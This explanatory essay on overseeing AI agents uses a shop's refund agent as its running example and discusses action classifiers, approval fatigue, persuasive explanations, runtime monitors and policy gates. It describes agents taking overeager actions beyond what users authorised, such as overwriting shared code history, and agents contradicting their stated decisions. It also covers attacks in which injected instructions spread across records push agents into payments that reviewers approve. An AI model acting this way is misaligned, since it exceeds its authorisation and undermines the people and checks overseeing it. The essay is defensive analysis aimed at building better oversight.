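1. The agent produces four lines of reasoning under instructions that encourage different approaches, such as starting from the evidence or starting from assumptions.
2. It selects two that differ in structure, so that they are less likely to share a mistake.
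3. An audit looks for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular arguments and unjustified inferences, and records the step where each one occurs.
4. The agent repairs only the faulty steps and repeats the audit, for up to ten rounds, before committing to an answer.

In one example, the agent had to find the seating capacity of an arena. It guessed a range of 3,500 to 4,000 and settled on 3,700. The audit flagged the guess as unjustified, and the agent replaced it with a figure from one of its sources.

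On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, 81.36% of SAVER's lines of reasoning had no detected faults. The figure was 24.89% for an ordinary chain of thought and 36.74% for a method in which several agents debate the answer. The audit procedure that produced these scores also guided SAVER's repairs, so independent judges might have found a smaller gap.

Yuan and colleagues call this improvement an increase in faithfulness, but by "faithful" they mean that the available evidence supports the reasoning. Reasoning can be supported by the evidence without showing what produced the answer.

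The accuracy figures also raise doubts about how much the repairs affected the answers. Without the repair stage, only 33.68% of the reasoning was free of faults, but the agent gave exactly the right answer to 44.0% of the questions, compared with 43.7% with repairs. If the answers depended heavily on the faulty steps, fixing so many of them should have changed accuracy more. The repairs may have corrected about as many answers as they spoiled, or many of the repaired steps may never have determined the answer. SAVER's tests involved answering questions and checking factual claims, so they don't show whether an audit would keep an agent from taking a harmful action.

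### From a rate to a guarantee

Prompts and training can make an agent's reasons govern its actions more often. But if the shop's agent contradicted its own stated decision in 0.7% of cases, as Haiku did at poker, it would still do so on about 70 of its 10,000 daily refunds. If it misapplied a rule in 6.8% of cases, that would affect 680. Both rates come from play in which nobody was trying to cause a mistake. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, someone who could retry the same request 100 times would have roughly an even chance of succeeding at least once.

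The shop can get firmer assurance by moving some of these steps out of the model. A gate that compares the stated amount with the tool call on every refund would catch all 70 mismatches. For refunds that depend only on recorded facts and a written rule, a solver working from the order record would also prevent the misapplications.

Neither would reveal an influence that the agent leaves out. The hint experiments could measure omissions only because the researchers had planted the hints, whereas the shop doesn't know which customers have influenced its agent, or how.

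## Whether reviewers decide better when they read the system's reasons

The shop may not know what influenced its agent, but it can still have a member of staff or a second model review a refund before the money goes out. Either reviewer could read the agent's note first. Supporters of showing the note argue that a proposed action often makes little sense without it. The $40 credit for the late birthday present, for example, would look too generous. Critics reply that the agent writes the note to accompany its own request, and that a fluent note may persuade the reviewer to pay $480 when the figures alone would have raised doubts.

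Reasons improve review only if they help the reviewer tell good proposals from bad ones. Researchers use *over-reliance* for accepting a system's output when it is wrong and *under-reliance* for rejecting it when it is right, and both can occur at once. If reasons just make reviewers approve more often, reviewers will wrongly block fewer proposals but let more harmful ones through.

### A reviewer that never reads the agent's reasons

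Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user for permission before running commands or changing files. In *auto mode*, a second language model, called the classifier, decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, describes three tiers of action:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without review. So do actions that match the user's own "always allow" rules, except rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
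2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the verdict is "allow", the action runs. Otherwise, it examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second verdict is final. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives an explanation so that it can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and prompts the user.

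At both stages, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool results and anything the agent wrote about its actions. The agent's explanation therefore has no more effect here than at a policy gate, even though a language model makes the decision.

Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning from the classifier mainly because an agent could write a persuasive rationalisation, for instance that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It wants the classifier to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". It also removes tool results, because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Without those results, if a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. The classifier will also miss a bad intention that appears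 only in the agent's reasoning, and Anthropic leaves such cases to chain-of-thought monitoring.

Anthropic tested other versions of the classifier on a set of *overeager* actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Performance fell when the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and that the agent's framing influenced the verdict. But the test added the messages and tool results together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's reasons, and the length of the tool results alone could have lowered performance.

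In another version, the classifier received only the tool calls. It missed the fewest harms of any version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. It evidently needed some context, which the user's messages could supply.

### Mistaking a vague request for consent

The March post reports these error rates:

| | False blocks (10,000 real tool calls) | Missed harms (52 real overeager actions) | Missed harms (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
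|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so reducing false blocks risks missing more harms. The 17% figure is also imprecise. It amounts to about 9 of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The request doesn't mention overwriting anything, but the classifier treats it as permission. Removing the agent's text can't prevent this error, because the classifier derives the bad justification from the user's own words. If the shop's manager told the agent to "make this customer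 happy", a similar reviewer might treat the instruction as consent to the $480 refund.

Giving the classifier more facts helped it catch more attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by telling the classifier more about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic has also changed the default classifier from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the March error rates may no longer hold.

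OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a reviewing model typically receives the user's messages and the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that this reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's restricted workspace and caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Testers also misled it into approving commands that the user hadn't approved.

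The tests don't show that visible messages caused the drop in missed harms from 17% to 9.7%, because Anthropic used real incidents and OpenAI used constructed ones, with different models and different rules about which actions need review. A fair test would run one reviewer on the same actions with and without the agent's messages.

### People at the permission prompt

Whether 17% is acceptable depends partly on how much people would have missed. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage.

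The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 planted commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. They stopped about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester faced one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who had clicked through 50 prompts might have been less careful from the start, unless the vendor chose the timing at random. The decline is still what one would expect from *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

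Anthropic ran and published this study, and it sells the product that came out ahead. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a mistake, and developers protecting their own work might review commands more carefully. The post also doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands. The study is good evidence that a stream of permission prompts gives weak protection, but it did not vary whether testers saw the agent's reasons, so it can't show whether reading them would have helped.

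Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allow such analysis. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

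### Why a rejected plan is not a better review

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's requests for a single permission but 39% of its plans. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, so it is closer to a statement of reasons than a bare command is. People may review better when they can read the agent's thinking, but these rates alone don't establish that.

But a rejection rate doesn't measure accuracy. If 3% of commands were harmful and users rejected exactly those, they would have made no mistakes. Users who rejected 39% of plans at random would catch only about 39% of the bad ones. Anthropic accepts that most permission prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

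"No" also means something different in the two cases. In Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the option for declining a plan is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change. Someone who likes most of a plan but wants a different file name would choose this option, which is useful collaboration but doesn't mean they caught an error.

Prompts also differ in how much they show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and before-and-after views of file edits give users the most information, but that the most common prompt in products is a single-line raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counted uninformative prompts as a contributing factor in 31 of 290 incident reports. If an agent asks to run a setup script, for example, adding the note "installs the project" would make the prompt easier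 to read but wouldn't help the reviewer judge whether to approve it.

Longer prompts do not fully solve the problem either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that more transparency does not always make oversight easier. It suggests that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

### Following more or judging better

Isolating the effect of reasons requires comparing people who get advice alone with people who get the same advice and an explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports such a comparison, measuring *appropriate reliance*, the share of trials in which a person followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. The score was 61.8% with advice alone and 63.9% with written explanations added. It was 63.1% when people got separate advice for each type of input, and 66.9% when they also got explanations.

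These gains came from people following the advice more often, not from getting better at telling good advice from bad. Across all conditions, they overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. These figures imply that the advice was right about three-quarters of the time, so someone who always followed it would have outscored all four groups. With advice that accurate, anything that makes people follow it more often raises their scores. If an agent's proposals were mostly wrong, the same increase in compliance would do harm.

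*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of decision support. Written explanations slightly improved how well people's reliance matched the quality of the advice, but the effect was not statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence level produced a statistically significant improvement.

Explanations can also be very persuasive. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin published an experiment with 50 analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data. The analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms, and the evaluation required four choices of method. For each choice, the researchers picked one of two reasonable options at random and instructed the agent to argue for it without distorting the data.

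According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the experiment, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Among analysts who had already stated a preference, 60% switched when the agent disagreed and 6% switched when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% credited them to the AI. Still, 52% said the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. So when reviewers say they decided independently, that is not very reliable evidence that they did.

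Both options in the experiment were defensible, so the results show that the agent influenced the analysts, not that it led them into error. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article, reports a much weaker effect on the analysts' final recommendation about the programme, which missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the main analysis (p = 0.069). The experiment also didn't separate the effect of the agent's arguments from that of its recommendation, and a suggestion alone can mislead people. The same article describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi in which deliberately wrong AI suggestions reduced people's accuracy to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled.

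Some explanations improve decisions. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the AI's prediction. In a manufacturing task, domain experts who received heatmaps with the predictions had a median error rate one-fifth that of experts who received only the predictions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers and more on its correct ones when sources were provided. Heatmaps show people where to look and sources give them something to open, but a paragraph of argument may do neither.

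### Showing facts from outside the agent

A reviewer can have plenty of context without reading the agent's account. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested approval screens that added facts from a separate recorder of the agent's actions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the request alone gives no sign of the problem.

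The study divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
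| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and highlighted the two log entries that proved it. It did not label the request a violation, so the volunteers still had to compare the consequence with the user's instructions.

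Between the first version and the last, approval of unsafe requests fell by about 31 percentage points and approval of legitimate ones by about 6. The volunteers were better at telling the two apart with the last version, but took twice as long. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two versions was a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on several linked steps, the volunteers did equally badly with both of these versions, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

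Only 20 people used each version, and they knew the requests were part of a study. Reviewers would probably pay less attention if one request in a thousand were bad than if half were. Hossain and colleagues also warn that a confident but mistaken summary could mislead reviewers, and they propose testing whether reviewers notice errors planted in such summaries.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested whether an agent's own reasons help reviewers, using 15 language models as the reviewers. The models caught 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw a card built from the actual call. Removing the agent's explanation from that card changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. For these reviewers, the explanation was a poor substitute for the facts and added almost nothing to them, though people might respond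 differently.

### The cost of checking a reason

Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that explanations can increase over-reliance unless they make the AI's output cheaper to verify. A simple calculation shows why cost matters so much. If a check always catches the error it looks for, it is worth making when:

c < p · L

Here c is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the proposal is wrong, and L is the loss if a wrong proposal goes through. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the shop's refunds is $400 too high. The expected loss per refund is then 40 cents. At a staff wage of $30 an hour, a one-minute check costs 50 cents and isn't worth making, but a ten-second check costs about 8 cents and is.

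The calculation is also one way to explain approval fatigue. After 50 harmless prompts, a reviewer may reasonably estimate that p is very small and stop checking, even though the next command could be dangerous. A reason that sounds convincing lowers that estimate further without making the proposal safer, while a reason that points to evidence lowers c.

The shop's reviewer can check almost nothing in a reason like "Item arrived damaged, refund allowed under policy." If the agent writes "Headphones, $80, order record attached" instead, the reviewer can see in seconds that a $480 payment is wrong. Likewise, the agent could link the $40 birthday credit to the message in which the customer mentioned the birthday. The reviewer would still have to judge whether $40 was proportionate, but would no longer depend on the agent's summary of what the customer said.

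Other reasons are hard to check however well the agent presents them. If the agent writes that the customer was deeply upset, the reviewer might have to call the customer to verify this. Most reviewers won't do that for $40, so they may believe the note without having a practical way to test it.

If a program can easily check something, such as the price of the headphones, the shop should put that check in a gate and run it on every refund. The agent's reasons help a human reviewer most when the check is quick for a person but hard to automate, such as looking at a customer's photograph to see whether the headband has snapped.

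## Whether the requirements that matter can be written as checks, and what checking costs

A program can compare a refund with a price, but many requirements are harder to check. Some can't be enforced by a gate no matter how clear they are, while others could be if someone managed to turn them into tests.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out the limits of a simple monitor. It watches one run of a program step by step and can intervene only by stopping the run before a step that would break the requirement.

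Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that nothing bad ever happens. If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at a definite step, and nothing that follows can repair it. With σ for a run and P for the set of acceptable runs:

σ ∉ P → some finite opening part of σ has no continuation in P

"No refund exceeds the price paid" is a safety property. Once the agent has refunded $480 for the $80 headphones, nothing it does next can undo the violation, so the monitor has to stop the run just before the payment.

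"Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" is a *liveness property*, which requires that something good eventually happens. If a customer has waited a month, the shop might still pay tomorrow, so the monitor can never identify a step that broke the requirement, and stopping the run would ensure that the customer is never paid.

A deadline of 14 days would turn this into a safety property, because a shop that hasn't met it by day 15 has definitely failed. But a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce the deadline, because it can't stop time from passing.

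Schneider's monitor also checks only one run at a time. Enforcing "A threat of a bad review must not change the refund" requires comparing what the agent did with what it would have done without the threat, and one run contains only the first. A gate therefore has to enforce a stricter rule. The Datalog monitor FORGE, for example, blocks an agent that has read a secret from sending outside emails, whether or not the secret affected their wording.

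Monitors that can alter actions can enforce more requirements than those that can only stop the run. Suppose the shop requires a matching entry in its accounts for every refund. If a monitor that can only stop the run allows the payment, the agent may crash before it writes the entry, but stopping the run may prevent a refund that the agent would have recorded properly. A monitor that can delay actions can hold the payment until the agent writes the entry, then release both. Researchers call monitors that can suppress and insert actions *edit automata*. A monitor that can insert actions could also meet the 14-day deadline by paying the refund itself.

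But to do that, the monitor would have to know whom to pay and how much, so it would need to do part of the agent's job. Also, delaying an action works only if the agent can continue without seeing the result.

This theory takes the requirement as given. "No credit is out of proportion to the trouble caused" is a safety property, but a gate can't enforce it without a way to compute whether a credit is proportionate.

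### Turning a written policy into checks

*Think Before You Act* (October 2026) presents a system called JevAct and tests how much protection a company can get from its existing written policy. Before the agent starts work, JevAct uses a language model to convert the policy into checks for each tool that changes something. Code checks facts in the records, such as how many hours ago a customer booked a flight. Yes-or-no questions cover the conversation, such as whether the customer asked to cancel or only asked about cancelling. A logical expression then combines the answers. For example, the airline policy allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds.

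When the agent proposes a call, a separate model named Kev answers the questions. Kev gives a probability for each fixed answer and writes no text. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. It returns a flagged call to the agent with an explanation, and the agent can try again. After two flags, however, the agent's next proposal runs without a check, so JevAct can only delay a persistent agent.

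The researchers ran each task three times and counted the tasks that an agent solved every time:

| Type of task | Agents tested | Average change with JevAct | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom troubleshooting | 8 | +16.9 points | +6.1 to +41.2 |
| Airline customer service | 6 | +3.0 points | −4.0 to +10.0 |
| Tool use without a written policy | 9 | +3.2 points | +0.1 to +9.6 |

The telecom tasks had an extra check to keep agents from giving up too early, which barred them from handing the customer over while a required troubleshooting step was untried. A gate can enforce this rule because it is a safety property, but no gate can enforce "fix the customer's phone", which is a liveness property. The check removes one common way of failing and probably explains much of the telecom gain, although the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

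The gain also depended on which model simulated the customer. The main tests used GPT-4.1. With gpt-oss-120b, the telecom gain disappeared (a change of −1.8 points, 95% interval −7.9 to +4.4). Real customers may behave differently from both models, so a company would have to test the gate on conversations with its own customers.

A smaller test on airline tasks measured how much each kind of check helped. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success in a single run of 50 tasks was 50% without JevAct, 57% with Kev's questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Flagging every call once without checking it left success at 50%. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, flagging every call this way helped as much as the full system, so that agent may have benefited just from having a second try.

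The most important limitation was that the compiled questions covered the airline's policy but not the customer's request. The researchers had labelled 260 airline calls as correct or incorrect. Of the 101 incorrect calls, 42 failed none of the questions, so even a judge that answered every question perfectly would have missed them. Kev itself caught 32 of the 101 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 159 correct calls.

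The shop could easily face the same problem. Suppose an order contains the headphones and a speaker, each costing $80. The customer asks to return the speaker, and the agent refunds the headphones. The refund satisfies every rule because the amount is right, the item is in the order and the return period is still open, but it is for the wrong item.

### Tracking what the user has authorised

To catch that mistake, a gate needs to keep a record of what the customer asked for and update it when the customer changes their mind. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps this record as a graph. Each node holds something the user has approved, a fact from a trusted database, or a consequence computed from these. Links show which nodes depend on which.

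Suppose a user approves a fare of up to $100 and the current fare is $80. The payment is authorised while this product equals 1:

auth(payment) = current(payment) × [fare ≤ limit] × auth(limit)

Each factor is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the fare rises to $120, the middle factor becomes 0. The system then asks the user to raise the limit for that booking and keeps the other approvals. If the user changes one passenger's travel date, the approvals that depended on the old date lapse, but those for the other passenger stay valid.

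Some consequences need separate approval. In one example, a user who pays a $348 fare with a $500 certificate that gives no change must approve both the payment and the loss of the remaining $152. But the user can't waive a business rule. The gate checks everything again just before the action runs.

The researchers tested three models, each on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. The number of tasks with at least one unsafe change fell from 75 without a gate to 8 with this one. Task success improved or stayed the same in five of the six combinations of model and domain. Each task ran only once, with a simulated user. Two language models judged which changes were safe, and a person settled their disagreements.

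No language model takes part in the gate's decision. Developers write the rules, and the user must type exactly "CONFIRM" to approve an action. The confirmation step therefore still depends on human judgement and carries a risk of approval fatigue, because a confirmation typed out of habit authorises the action just as a careful one does.

### Checking each call against the request

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) relies less on the user. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, how often the agent may use it, and where its important inputs must come from. If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a certain bill, the permission covers one payment of $100, and the recipient must come from that bill. A conventional program then checks every call against this list.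 If an attacker's message persuades the agent to pay a different account, the program blocks the call, even though payment is a permitted tool and the amount is right.

The initial list often omits a step that turns out to be necessary. When the agent proposes such a step, another model decides whether to add a permission for it. That model receives the user's request and a description of the permission, but not the actual values, such as the account number. The conventional program still checks those values before the call runs.

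A test with the model Llama 3.3 70B removed parts of the system to see what each contributes:

| Version | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Model reviews per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| Without checks on where inputs come from | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
| Without permissions added later | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |
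| A model reviews every call instead | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |

Fixed checks on the inputs provided most of the security. The system needed the model's judgement mainly to let legitimate work continue. Without that judgement, the agent completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent did under attack.

Attackers can also exploit that judgement. In the hardest test, they spread their instructions across several records so that a harmful step would look like a necessary part of the job. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the success rate of these attacks from 76.3% to 29.4%. Li and colleagues attribute some of the remaining successful attacks to permissions that the reviewing model made too broad. In another test, the user's own request included the attacker's account number and described it as a new landlord's. The payment passed because the number had come from the user.

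Both systems treat the user's request as a source of authority, so they could help the shop catch a refund for the wrong item, but not the $480 refund that a customer demands for the headphones. The shop still needs its own price rule to catch that.

### Facts that are only probable

Some rules depend on facts that a gate can only estimate, such as whether a document is confidential or whether a photograph shows real damage. A simple gate converts each estimate into a yes or no, which can discard important information. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of containing company secrets and another a 25% chance. With a cut-off of 50%, the gate treats both as harmless. Yet the chance that at least one contains secrets is about 59% if the two cases are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

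In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) carry the probabilities through to the final decision. In their main example, an agent removes confidential material from file A, combines the result with file B, and sends the combined file to an outsider. File A has a 90% chance of being confidential and file B has a 20% chance. The removal tool fails 10% of the time.

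If these events are independent, file A contributes a risk of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The combined risk is then:

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the events may not be independent. The tool might fail only on confidential files, which raises file A's contribution to 0.1. File B might also be confidential only when file A causes no leak, so the two risks never overlap. In this worst case, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A gate that blocks risks of 30% or more would stop the file, but one that assumed independence would send it.

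In general, the method calculates:

R* = the highest probability of a violation under any pattern of links that fits the known facts

A bound of 30% means the risk is at most 30% and may be far lower. Computing R* exactly takes too long for a large task, because the number of possible situations doubles with each added fact. The researchers therefore use a faster calculation that tracks facts only in pairs. They prove that its answer is never below R*, so it can cause extra false blocks but can't understate the risk.

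The bound is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. To estimate how often a tool fails, Solko-Breslin and colleagues test it on known cases and take the upper end of a confidence interval. At 95% confidence, a tool that never failed in 100 trials would get an estimated failure rate of about 3%. They also assume that an attacker can't raise that rate, which is reasonable when the tool reads only trusted files, but much less so when the attacker writes the text that a detector has to classify.

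### Choosing between false blocks and missed harms

A probability doesn't tell the shop where to set its threshold. That depends on the cost of each kind of error. If a false block costs B, a missed harm costs L, and p is the probability that an action is harmful, blocking is the cheaper choice when:

p > B / (B + L)

Suppose wrongly stopping a refund costs the shop $5 in staff time and goodwill. If the possible loss is $400, the shop should block the refund when the chance of error is above about 1.2%. If the possible loss is $10, it should block only when the chance is above 33%. A single threshold for both would be too lax for the large refund or too strict for the small one.

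Gates are also limited by how many questions users are willing to answer. Wang and colleagues built 936 cases in which permissions or facts changed before an action, and allowed each system four answers from the user. Reusing old approvals led to unsafe actions in 702 cases. Discarding every approval and starting again led to none, but the system ran out of answers before it could carry out any action, so it got the right result only in the 25% of cases where it should have done nothing. Keeping only the unaffected approvals gave the right result in 91.7% of cases, also with no unsafe actions. The researchers designed these cases around the problem their system solves, so the percentages don't predict everyday performance.

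The computing time for checks is often a minor concern. ToolFence increased the average time for a set of tasks from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, while CaMeL, a stricter system that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, took 81.7 seconds. A customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice the extra four seconds, but a moving robot couldn't wait that long. Running Kev was estimated to cost less than a fifth of a cent per airline task.

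Getting the rules right takes more work, even when a model writes the first version. JevAct's developers dropped 17 of the 86 airline questions because Kev reported violations too often on ordinary calls. Corrections to the code reduced the code's false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct calls. The developers also left the check for giving up too early out of the airline tests, because it flagged 26% of the handovers in tasks that the agent had otherwise solved. On telecom tasks, where they kept it, the check required 193 of 245 troubleshooting steps that the customers didn't need. Authorization Closure Graph needs hand-written rules for each tool, and shields need a model of their environment, so this work must be repeated whenever the tools or environment change.

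### Checks that people switch off

People who find a gate too troublesome may loosen it or remove it. In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people use permission prompts in Claude Code:

- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.
- 62% of users had bypassed prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rules to let some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

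Some of these rules remove more protection than they appear to. 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs code in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so Anthropic considers such rules equivalent in practice to allowing every command.

As with its study of testers, Anthropic had an interest in showing that the prompts worked badly. The figures also don't measure how much harm followed, and some people may bypass prompts only in disposable environments, where a mistake does little damage. Still, the figures show that a gate can protect less in use than its test results suggest.

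The protection a gate provides is roughly:

share of harms stopped = share of harmful actions that reach the gate × share of those that it catches

If people bypass prompts in a quarter of sessions, and harmful commands are equally common in all sessions, prompts can stop at most 75% of those commands. A gate that stays on in every session and catches 80% of them would stop more.

The same could happen at the shop. Suppose a strict gate catches 95% of improper refunds but holds every request that lacks a photograph. Before Christmas the queue grows so long that the manager exempts a fifth of refunds. If those are as likely to be improper as the rest, the gate now stops 76% of improper refunds. A looser gate that catches 80% and never needs an exemption would stop more. The strict gate would do better only if more than about 84% of refunds still went through it.

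The shop could prevent exemptions by building the gate into the payment system, where staff can't turn it off as they could with a tool that each user configures. But staff who can't get an honest refund through might start paying customers from another account, and the shop would then lose complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem in the 1970s when they included "psychological acceptability" in their design principles, because people must find protection easy to use to apply it routinely.

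Making a gate strict only where false blocks are rare or the damage is permanent can reduce the pressure to remove it. Claude Code's auto mode is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who still wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The shop could likewise refuse every refund above the price paid, since few honest customers need one, and ask for photographs only when a claim is expensive enough to justify the delay.
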